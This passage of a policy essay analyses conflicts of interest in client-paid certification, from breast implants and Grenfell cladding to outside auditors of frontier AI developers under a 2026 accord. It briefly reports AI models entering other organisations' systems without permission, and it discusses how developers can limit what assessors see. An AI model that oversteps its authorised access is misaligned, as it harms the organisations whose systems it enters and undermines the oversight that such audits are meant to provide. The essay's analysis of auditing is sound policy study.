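TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) presents the certifier as a victim of the fraud, as the criminal courts had found. TÜV says its job was to check PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. The European Court of Justice had ruled that certifiers have no general duty to make unannounced visits, but must act on evidence that a product may break the rules. The French judges held that the missing gel was such evidence.

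TÜV also argued in court that, from 2002 to 2007, PIP's implants ruptured about as often as other makers', and that the rate rose only at the end of 2009. If so, anyone relying on reports of ruptures would have seen nothing unusual for about seven years.

The courts took even longer to establish the certifier's share of the blame. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, but in 2021 it found TÜV liable and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault but sent the question of damages to another court, because the Aix judges had held TÜV responsible for implants made before the fraud began.

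The courts faulted TÜV Rheinland for not looking hard enough, not for knowingly selling a false certificate. Concern for reputation may do less to prevent lax checks than to prevent lies. Suppose, with invented figures, that unannounced visits to every client would cost a certifier 5% of its yearly profit, and that a scandal would cost it ten years' profit. The visits pay for themselves only if they cut the yearly chance of a scandal by at least half a percentage point. A certifier that expects a client's fraud to stay hidden for years, and expects to survive the scandal, as TÜV Rheinland did, will skip the visits.

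The European Union later made unannounced audits compulsory for makers of medical devices. In 2026 TÜV-Verband, the trade association for TÜV companies, complained in *Medizinprodukte* that new EU plans would largely abolish these audits. Its members earn fees from audits, but unannounced ones would probably have caught PIP.

### The certificate for Grenfell's cladding

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread through cladding panels made by Arconic. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a non-profit body that manufacturers pay to assess building products, had certified the panels in January 2008.

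The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, found that certificates like this one had become a "powerful marketing tool". Arconic sent the certificate to the cladding contractor in April 2014 to support the use of its panels, and kept using it to market them until after the fire.

Manufacturers were responsible for much of the dishonesty. According to CIBSE Journal's *A disaster waiting to happen*, the Inquiry found that Arconic concealed for ten years how dangerous the panels were when folded into box shapes, as they were at Grenfell. Arconic also caused the BBA to print statements that Arconic knew were false.

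But the BBA was supposed to check. Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell* quotes the Inquiry's finding that the BBA had "an ingrained willingness to accommodate customers" and that its staff lacked expertise. The willingness to accommodate customers is close to catering, but the staff could have lacked expertise whoever paid the fee.

Having a second certifier did not help in the case of Kingspan's K15 insulation, which had certificates from both the BBA and Local Authority Building Control. The Construction Index's *Grenfell conclusions systematic dishonesty and widespread incompetence* reported that the Inquiry's chairman criticised both bodies for failing to examine manufacturers' information carefully enough. The Inquiry also criticised the UK Accreditation Service, which was supposed to oversee the certifiers.

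The BBA was still in business when the Inquiry reported, seven years after the fire. The Inquiry wanted a new construction regulator to take over certifying building products. In 2025 the government agreed to create a single regulator but said the regulator shouldn't issue certificates, because that would give it a conflict of interest. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Government Progress Report* (2026) shows that the government was still carrying out the Inquiry's recommendations in May 2026.

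By October 2026 the police had asked prosecutors to consider charges against 54 people and 20 companies and organisations. These include the housing ministry and the local council, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026). It is not clear whether they include a certifier.

The BBA's record also counts against Barnett's suggestion that non-profit certifiers are more careful. A non-profit has no shareholders to please, but it still needs its clients' fees to pay its staff.

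### Certifiers that other people check

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has been a client-paid certifier of electrical goods since 1894. Barnett reports that by 2009 it had more than 1,300 safety standards of its own and that it authorised its mark on 20 billion items that year.

Fire insurers backed UL in its early years because they had to pay for the fires that bad wiring caused. An insurer can send investigators to find out how a fire started. It also sees thousands of claims, so it can notice when one brand of heater keeps appearing in them. UL's inspectors also visit factories without warning.

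Researchers have studied UL much less closely than they have studied the rating agencies, so its good reputation is weaker evidence than it looks. Its commercial testing business went public in 2024 as UL Solutions. Barnett's theory predicts that such a change would loosen a certifier's standards, but it is too early to tell whether UL's have loosened.

Kosher food is a harder test, because a biscuit made with the wrong fat looks and tastes the same as a kosher one and makes nobody ill. Private agencies, paid by food companies, inspect the companies' factories and let them print the agency's symbol on the packet. *Kosher*, a 2013 book by the law professor Timothy Lytton, describes how this system became one of the more trusted forms of private regulation in the United States.

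In the early 20th century, kosher meat was notorious for fraud and racketeering, even though buyers cared a great deal about whether it was really kosher. Lytton credits the later improvement to independent agencies that adopted common standards, trained their inspectors and checked each other's work.

Kosher certification agencies have a selfish reason to check each other. A biscuit may contain an oil, a flavouring and an emulsifier that three other agencies have certified. If one of these turns out not to be kosher, neither is the biscuit, and the agency whose symbol is on the packet has to explain the mistake. It will stop accepting certificates from an agency it considers careless. Ingredient makers then have less reason to hire the careless agency, because they can't sell to the biggest food companies with its certificate.

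In this respect kosher agencies are closer to Friedman's protection agencies than to most certifiers. Strictly observant Jews are a small minority of kosher food buyers, but they complain loudly about lapses, and the other buyers benefit.

| Market | How soon does a failure show? | Can people trace it to the certifier? | Who wants strictness and can check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust tests | Almost never, for a single car | Only through audits | The state |
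| PIP's implants | After seven years | Yes, but the courts took 13 more years | The state, which was slow to look; patients couldn't check |
| Grenfell's cladding | Only in a fire | Yes, after a public inquiry | Nobody who did so in time; residents couldn't check |
| Electrical goods | Often soon, because many people use them | Usually, because the product carries the mark | Insurers |
| Kosher food | Rarely, unless somebody inspects | Yes, from the symbol on the packet | Rival agencies and observant buyers |

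The last column separates the successes from the failures better than the first column does. Kosher mistakes are at least as hard to see as the wrong gel, but the kosher market has people who check certificates and lose something if one is false. With so few markets to compare, this is only a plausible pattern. The comparison also makes client payment look less important than it did in the rating of mortgage securities, since clients pay the certifier in all five markets.

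### What would come to light in AI

Many failures of AI systems are noticed quickly. If a model leaks patients' records or gives customers the wrong refund, somebody is likely to complain within weeks. Tracing the fault is harder, because a leak could come from the model, from the hospital's own software or from an update that the developer released after the certifier had finished. A certificate that records which version the certifier tested would help to identify the source.

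A dangerous capability that a certifier misses may never be discovered. A model might be able to help somebody make a biological weapon, but if nobody asks it to, a careless certifier will have the same clean record as a careful one. If somebody does ask, the mistake could go unnoticed until there is an attack.

To compare these failures, we can replace p, the chance of exposure, with the product of the chance that the flaw is discovered, the chance that people then blame the certifier, and the share of its business that the certifier loses as a result. The figures here are invented.

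| Type of failure | Comes to light | People blame the certifier | Share of business lost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Missed dangerous capability | 2% | 90% | 100% | 1.8% |

If a certifier has six equal clients, and each is sure to find a more lenient certifier if refused, this product must be at least 17% for the certifier to stay honest. The threat of exposure is therefore just strong enough to keep it honest about data leaks, but much too weak to keep it honest about the dangerous capability. A product of 1.8% would be enough only if the certifier had at least 56 equal clients, and there are far fewer frontier developers than that.

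Even if false certificates were certain to be found out, a certifier would not be careful enough about disasters. Suppose its whole business is worth $100 million and a missed flaw has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the certifier's expected loss is at most $1 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than $1 million on a test that would remove the danger, although the test would be worth up to $100 million to everyone else.

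### Raising the chance of exposure

Compulsory incident reports would help most where small failures come before large ones. If a dangerous flaw caused ten near misses for every disaster, and developers had to report them, the chance of discovering the flaw might rise from 2% to about 20%. Clients would probably forgive a near miss more easily than a disaster. If the certifier lost half its business when the flaw was discovered, its expected loss would be about 9% of its business, enough to keep a certifier with twelve equal clients honest but not one with six.

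The reports would have to name the certifier, or they would damage only the developer's reputation. They also depend on somebody noticing the incident, and Anthropic took months to notice its models' break-ins. A certifier can sometimes catch a hidden problem sooner by comparing two sets of records, as TÜV could have done with the records of gel and implants. An AI certifier could compare the model versions a developer has run with those the developer submitted for testing.

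Repeat testing can reveal a serious flaw in a certified model even if the flaw never harms anyone. Suppose rivals retest a quarter of all certified models and detect 80% of the serious flaws in those they retest. The chance of discovering a serious flaw is then 20%.

A second test can expose a false certificate, as happened with Volkswagen's diesel cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency had certified them, partly on the company's word. Researchers at West Virginia University then measured emissions on the road and found some vehicles far above the legal limit, according to AEI's *The Volkswagen emissions scandal and the urge for collective punishment*. The cars contained software that recognised the official laboratory test, so repeating that test would not have revealed the excess emissions. The case also shows that public certifiers can be fooled.

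The researchers also had no need to win Volkswagen's business. A rival AI certifier might hope to work for the developer next year, which gives it a reason to judge the developer's current certificate leniently. If it relies on the same documents as the first certifier, it may repeat that certifier's mistake, as the two certificates for Kingspan's insulation suggest.

A failed retest doesn't show whether the first certifier was dishonest or unlucky. Suppose a careful certifier wrongly passes 10% of unsafe models and a lax one passes 30%. If clients leave any certifier that has wrongly passed five or more of the last 20 unsafe models it tested, they will leave the lax one about 76% of the time and the careful one about 4% of the time. But it could take years for a certifier to test 20 unsafe frontier models, and punishing certifiers for their first mistake instead would drive away careful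 ones too.

If certifiers published their methods, experts could spot a weak certificate without running a second test. They could see, for example, that a certifier had spent only two days looking for dangerous capabilities, or had tested only in English. Publishing methods would raise p for certifiers that do too little work, though it wouldn't catch one that lied about its results. It would also lower q, since insurers and customers could refuse certificates based on poor tests.

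If a certifier published everything about its tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and a detailed test for biological weapons might help someone build one. The certifier could instead publish the kinds of test it ran, the time it spent and the results, and show the questions only to other certifiers.

Other certifiers might have a good reason to read a frontier model's certificate. A hospital's diagnostic system may be built on such a model, and whoever certifies the system relies on the model's certificate and will be embarrassed if it is false. There could be hundreds of these certifiers, even with only six frontier developers, and most would not depend on those developers for fees. They would check whether the model leaks records or misreads scans, but would have little reason to check whether it can help make a weapon, because that flaw would probably never affect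 a hospital's system.

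## How paid assessment of AI developers has worked so far

Frontier models have very few certificates for rivals and hospitals to check. The White House accord should soon produce more. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. It is the closest thing so far to unlicensed client-paid certification of AI, because each company can choose its own auditor without a public body's approval.

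### What the six companies promised

The accord has four layers, according to Mascellino. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three.

The accord is not law. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord mentions possible later laws, so the companies have some reason to avoid an obviously worthless audit.

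On 3 December the companies accepted deadlines. By 31 December each should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have the board committee review its compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Stan pointed out that no deadline applies to the audits themselves.

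The companies will therefore choose their auditors at least a month before they have to finish their standards. Friedman also wanted protection agencies to choose a court before any dispute, but his courts would apply their own legal codes. An AI auditor, by contrast, could help its client write the standards and then judge the client by them. Desai warns that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls it is examining.

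The board committee will be the main reader of these audits. Directors who might be blamed for a disaster have reason to want the truth, so an auditor may be franker with them than in a public certificate. But Mascellino, in describing the accord, mentions no duty to publish the reports. If a lax auditor's report stays private, outsiders won't be able to tell that the auditor was lax.

### The auditors' complaint

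Some auditors want stricter rules for their own profession. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of assessors' work. The commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

Both have an interest in the outcome. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, and a rule that excludes careless auditors could also exclude cheap ones that do good work. But buyers who can't tell a careful audit from a careless one have no reason to pay extra for the careful one, which is the problem Klein and Leffler described.

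The largest developers are unlikely to choose an auditor on price, though. Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. A $10 million audit would be about 0.03% of that, so OpenAI would gain little by finding one at half the price. It would gain more from an auditor that finished sooner, asked to see less or was less likely to delay a release. Smaller developers have more reason to care about the fee.

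### What OpenAI's assessors can see

OpenAI has already named some of its outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, lists four:

- Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour
- Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally
- METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do
- Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining them

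*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible and considers all four assessors good choices. OpenAI's selection is some evidence against a race to the bottom, since a developer that only wanted a favourable report could have picked assessors with less to lose.

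In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. OpenAI's programme falls well short of that, according to researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

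Under Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI, OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to talk to the assessors. If any other employee approaches them, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

In a hypothetical company of 500 employees, five know about a serious problem. An assessor that interviews 20 employees at random has about a 19% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If each of the five has a 10% chance of approaching the assessor privately, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If knowing that the assessor must first tell their employer cuts each one's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one approaches the assessor falls to about 10%.

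A developer can influence an assessment through the access it gives as well as the fees it pays. If the assessor never sees unfavorable evidence, the developer can get a better result without asking for one. An assessor that complains about limited access may also lose the access it has.

OpenAI also has a say in when the public learns of a problem. Its principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But if the final report describes only the repaired system, readers won't learn how bad the original was or how long the repair took. Assessors could avoid this by publishing the dates on which they found and retested each flaw.

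OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, invested in Goodfire in 2025. That investment could make Goodfire harsher towards OpenAI, while a fee from OpenAI could make it more lenient, so readers should know about both kinds of tie.

### Free credits and redacted evidence

METR is funded by donations and says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It does accept free access to their models and free credits for running them.

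METR used about $400,000 worth of these credits to investigate OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI supplied the credits, and the model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the incident.

Free credits are less tempting than cash because METR can't pay salaries with them. But a developer can affect how thorough an investigation is by limiting how many credits it supplies. Suppose an investigator needs $400,000 of credits to search all the relevant records, and only one record reveals the cause. With only $100,000 of credits from the developer and no other funds, the investigator has about a 25% chance of reading that record.

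Using a related model also creates a risk of shared mistakes, because models in one family may overlook the same kind of misbehaviour in each other's records. METR's investigation didn't necessarily make this mistake. Checking a sample of the records by hand or with another company's model would reduce the risk, although the second option could mean giving a rival confidential information.

In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Separately, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

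METR's criticism is evidence of its independence, because an assessor that depended on Anthropic's goodwill might have kept quiet. The evidence is imperfect because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and news of faster progress may please investors. It may also worry safety researchers, some of whom responded by calling for new regulation.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and the public at least knows about the redactions. But outsiders can't check METR's main conclusion against the best evidence for it, so they have to rely on METR's reputation, which is what Buck means by "evidence-laundering". A less careful assessor could have published the same conclusion with the same redactions.

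### Proposed rules for independence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest proposal for dealing with these problems. It notes that developers usually grant access to private information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

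Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard terms of engagement would prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. People moving between an AI company and an audit firm, in either direction, would face a waiting period. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

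Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much trust readers can place in an audit. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They regard level 1 as the best current practice and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for leading developers. Level 2 requires more private information and less reliance on the company's statements. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

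These levels could help with the problem of narrow scope. A board could compare a level 1 audit of one company with a level 2 audit of another without treating them as equivalent. But the auditor and its client might both want to claim a higher level than the work justified, so somebody would also have to check the claimed level.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. This would be close to a licensing scheme. They also want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients.

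The paper's authors include people from Apollo, METR and Transluce, so some of the organisations the rules would govern helped write them. Others come from Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, and from LawAI, which has criticised the leading plans for them. Not every author endorsed every claim, but the paper suggests that people who disagree about licensing can agree that auditors need protection from their clients.

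AEF-1, a standard from a group of assessment organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A shared standard can help even if no government enforces it. An assessor that refuses bad terms on its own may lose the job to a rival, but if all the respected assessors refuse them, the developer has to improve its offer or hire someone less respected. The standard gives less protection if readers of an assessment don't care whether the assessor is respected.

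### Certificates for AI agents

A more conventional market is developing for assessing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as answering customers or changing computer records. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance start-up. According to Desai, they combine a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant checks a company's controls over matters such as security, with AIUC-1 certification, which adds quarterly technical tests of the agents themselves.

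Quarterly tests are clearly better than annual ones, because if an update introduces a flaw at a random time, the next test is on average six weeks away instead of six months. But some developers update their models almost weekly, so a certified agent could go through about 13 versions between quarterly tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

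Many companies sell agents, which helps keep certifiers honest. A certifier with 200 equal clients would lose only 0.5% of its business by refusing one. An insurer that pays when a certified agent fails also has reason to want strict tests, as the fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories did.

Price competition among certifiers may do more harm in the market for AI agents than among frontier developers. A small company that sells an agent may need a certificate only because large customers ask for one. If those customers check for the certificate but never read the report, the company will do best to buy the cheapest certificate they accept.

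### New York's compulsory bias audits

New York City has required audits of AI products for longer than anywhere else. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They may use a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results.

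The auditor calculates impact ratios. If a tool advances 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, but US officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. An employer that publishes 0.75 may therefore give evidence to people who want to sue it. The fine for breaking the city's law is at most $500 the first time and $1,500 each time after that.

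Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that play a large enough part in an employer's decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore can't tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

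New York City did little to check whether companies were complying with Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Even an honest audit can hide a problem at one employer, because employers may share an audit that pools their data. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, and each has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. The tool advances 40% of the men at every employer. It advances 36% of the women at nine of them but only 24% at the tenth, whose own impact ratio is 0.6. Across all ten employers, it advances 34.8% of the women, so the pooled ratio is 0.87. The tenth employer can publish that ratio without anyone having made a mistake.

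Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed people working under the law. They found that the law didn't clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, software sellers and employers had to work this out themselves. The White House accord doesn't define auditors' independence either.

The New York evidence is of little use for telling whether auditors cater to their clients, because calculating a ratio leaves less room for leniency than judging whether a frontier model is safe, and most employers never published an audit. The evidence does show that making audits compulsory achieves little if companies can decide for themselves whether the law applies and officials rarely check.

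### A market with six large clients

If a refused client were sure to find a more lenient auditor (q = 1), the earlier condition, p ≥ s × q, would require at least a 17% chance of exposure (p) for an auditor that worked equally for all six signatories (s = 1/6). If each signatory instead hired a different specialist with no other work, each client would be its auditor's entire business (s = 1), and exposure would have to be certain.

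Auditors with other clients would be under less pressure. Freedman and Hadfield name METR, Apollo, the biosecurity group SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and large audit firms as organisations that already have much of the necessary expertise. A large audit firm might get less than 1% of its income from AI developers, although the partner who handles a developer's account may depend heavily on that client.

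Under the accord, q could be high because nobody can disqualify an auditor, but publicity may lower it. Journalists and critics quickly compared OpenAI's programme with Altman's promise, and they would probably notice if OpenAI replaced METR with an unknown firm after a harsh report. They would have more trouble noticing if OpenAI gave METR less to examine.

The value of p may be higher for the controls the accord covers than for a hidden ability to help make a weapon. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents that occurred during testing. If an auditor approves weak controls, another incident could reveal the mistake fairly soon.

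Suppose weak controls have a 50% chance of causing an incident within a year, and the public has an 80% chance of hearing about it. If the public hears, there is a 50% chance that people blame the auditor, which then loses half its business. The auditor's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10% of its business. If the auditor has six equal clients, that loss is enough to keep it honest when q is 0.5, because the threshold is then about 8%, but not when q is 1.

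The client also has some control over this risk, because the public often learns of an incident only if the company discloses it. If the chance that the public hears about an incident falls from 80% to 40%, the auditor's expected loss falls to 5%, though it is too low to deter lax auditing in either case. A developer willing to hide incidents therefore makes it safer for its auditor to be lax, even if it never asks for a favour.

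An assessor like METR risks losing access rather than fees, so s is better understood as the share of its valuable work that depends on one developer's private information. The meaning of q also changes, because a developer that volunteers for an assessment can stop inviting a strict assessor without having to find a more lenient one. The accord limits this only slightly, since a company can keep its promise by hiring a single auditor of any kind.

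### Signs of a race to the bottom

| Possible sign | Evidence so far | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors accept too narrow a scope | OpenAI gives less access than Altman promised, though probably more than most outside evaluators had before | Published terms of access, compared from year to year |
| Careless auditors undercut careful ones | Auditors have warned of it | Fees and hours worked on similar audits |
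| Clients leave strict auditors | The auditors hired under the accord haven't come up for renewal | A list of auditors hired and dropped, with reasons |
| Strictness falls as certifiers enter | Nobody has a long enough record to compare | Several certifiers testing the same model |
| Certified models fail more often | Too few certificates exist | Years of certificates matched with incidents |

Of these problems, only limited access is already visible, and it isn't yet evidence of a decline. Outside assessors started with very little access, so OpenAI can break a generous promise and still give them more than before. The trend will be clearer when OpenAI renews or replaces its assessors. If METR reports an unwelcome finding and OpenAI keeps METR but reduces its access, a list of approved auditors would not show the change.

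Auditors hired for a year in December 2026 would come up for renewal at the end of 2027. By then, the AI developers that hired them would know which auditors had caused delays or written harsh reports. The developers' customers and the public would not know this unless the developers published the reports.

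## What changes when someone else chooses or pays the certifier

A developer can't drop a harsh auditor at renewal time if someone else chooses the auditor. Researchers have tested this kind of change in a large experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat began requiring some of its dirtiest factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

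The rules for this market included several of the protections that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors that filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

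Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They put about half of the factories, chosen at random, under new rules:

1. A random draw assigned an auditor to each factory.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat a fifth of the measurements.
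4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose figures best matched the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of the factories they checked met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements put 59% of those factories above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings. The new rules cut that figure by about 80%.

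Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The factories' emissions also fell, by 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group also raised the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank by a third to a half.

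Every factory in the new system got the whole package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each rule contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this rule had its own effect, but in the second year no group of factories had the other new rules without it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on each other. An auditor could hand a higher fee back to the factory as a kickback. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would weigh the risk from repeat checks against the business that a lenient reputation brings. And an assigned auditor can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover it.

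Gujarat later adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. According to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study, the regulator approved the change in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and the factory pays a fixed price. In the experiment, a central fund paid the auditors, so the results don't show whether random assignment works as well when the factory pays. If it does, removing the factory's choice of auditor matters more than having someone else pay.

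### Six developers instead of 473 factories

Random assignment brings q close to zero in the earlier condition for honesty, p ≥ s × q, because a refused client cannot turn to another certifier. Even a small chance of exposure then keeps a certifier honest, unless the client offers a bribe. This is a large advantage in a market with six clients.

But the repeat checks worked in Gujarat because auditors filed so many readings, about 13,000 in two years. If each of six AI developers had one assessment a year, repeating a fifth of them would produce about one check a year, too few to tell a careless assessor from an unlucky one.

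Pollution is also easier to measure. Two engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar results, while two honest assessors may disagree about whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. If pay depended on matching a second assessor, both would have a reason to run only the standard tests, and they would miss the same dangers. It would be safer to pay assessors for finding flaws that others can reproduce, though in Bova and colleagues' model of bounties, such payments stop once developers behave well.

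The draw would raise practical difficulties too. An assessor needs time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex work of this kind. A developer would also object to opening its records to an assessor with ties to a rival, as Goodfire has to Anthropic. Each developer could reject assessors with a declared conflict, but if only four assessors are qualified, a developer could choose its own by rejecting the other three.

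Assigning assessors also doesn't determine how much access they get. A developer that can't replace a strict assessor can still withhold information from it, so the rules would have to specify which records and employees the assessor can access.

### Readers, boards and shared funds

If readers paid for certificates, certifiers would have less reason to please developers. Moody's originally sold its ratings this way, but readers tend to share what they buy. Suppose a rating costs $100,000 to produce and is worth $20,000 to each of ten investment funds. The rating is worth producing, but if the first buyer shares it with the other nine, the agency collects only $20,000.

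A few agencies paid by investors have survived, and they may improve the ratings of the others. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (2014), the economist Han Xia found that S&P's ratings of companies followed credit risk more closely after Egan-Jones, which investors then paid, began rating the same companies. Becker and Milbourn had found the opposite when Fitch, which issuers pay, gained market share. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so something else may have changed at the same time. Still, the result suggests that a small rival with different customers can do more to improve ratings than a large one competing for the same clients.

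Hospitals and banks could subscribe to independent reports on AI models. Unless the developer cooperated, the assessor would see only what any user can see, and subscribers would pay mostly for tests of dangers to themselves. Life insurers' use of private bond ratings also suggests that some readers don't want accurate reports.

In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board, made up mostly of investors, that would assign a rating agency to each new structured-debt deal. The issuer would still have paid the agency. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead told the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system unless it found something better. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never created the board.

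A board can assign work by lot, but then a good agency earns no more than a bad one. To reward accuracy instead, the board needs a record of failures to judge agencies by. Bonds default often enough to provide one, but frontier AI models have not yet caused enough serious accidents to rank assessors by.

Developers could also pay into a common fund. Anthropic (2026) proposes requiring frontier developers to engage outside evaluators, and according to Fathom, Anthropic's framework also supports pooled funding. Under an earlier, more detailed plan in Tech Policy Press, each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors, rotate them, and give them a protected way to report interference.

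A fund that developers pay into protects an assessor better against one angry developer than against all of them. If one of six equal contributors leaves a voluntary fund after a harsh report, the fund loses a sixth of its income but can keep the assessor. The managers have nobody else to ask for money if all six want quicker and gentler assessments. Legally required contributions would remove the threat of developers withdrawing their money.

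The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit. This is the AI proposal closest to the Gujarat rules, but developers could opt out of the fees, and those that expect a bad result have the most reason to do so.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the certifier? | Who pays? | Who loses if the certifier is too lenient? |
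|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central fund | People who breathe or drink the pollution; the auditor, if a repeat check exposes it |
| Investor-paid ratings | Investors | Investors | Investors; the agency, if they cancel their subscriptions |
| Assignment board | The board | The issuer | Investors; the agency, if the board gives it less work |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | Developers jointly | Users and bystanders; the assessor, if the fund drops it |
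| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Users and bystanders; the auditor, if it loses its accreditation |
| Compulsory liability insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, up to the policy's limit; victims above it |
| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | Users and bystanders |

In most of these arrangements, whoever picks the certifier loses little money if the certifier is wrong. An insurer could lose billions.

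### Insurers as protection agencies

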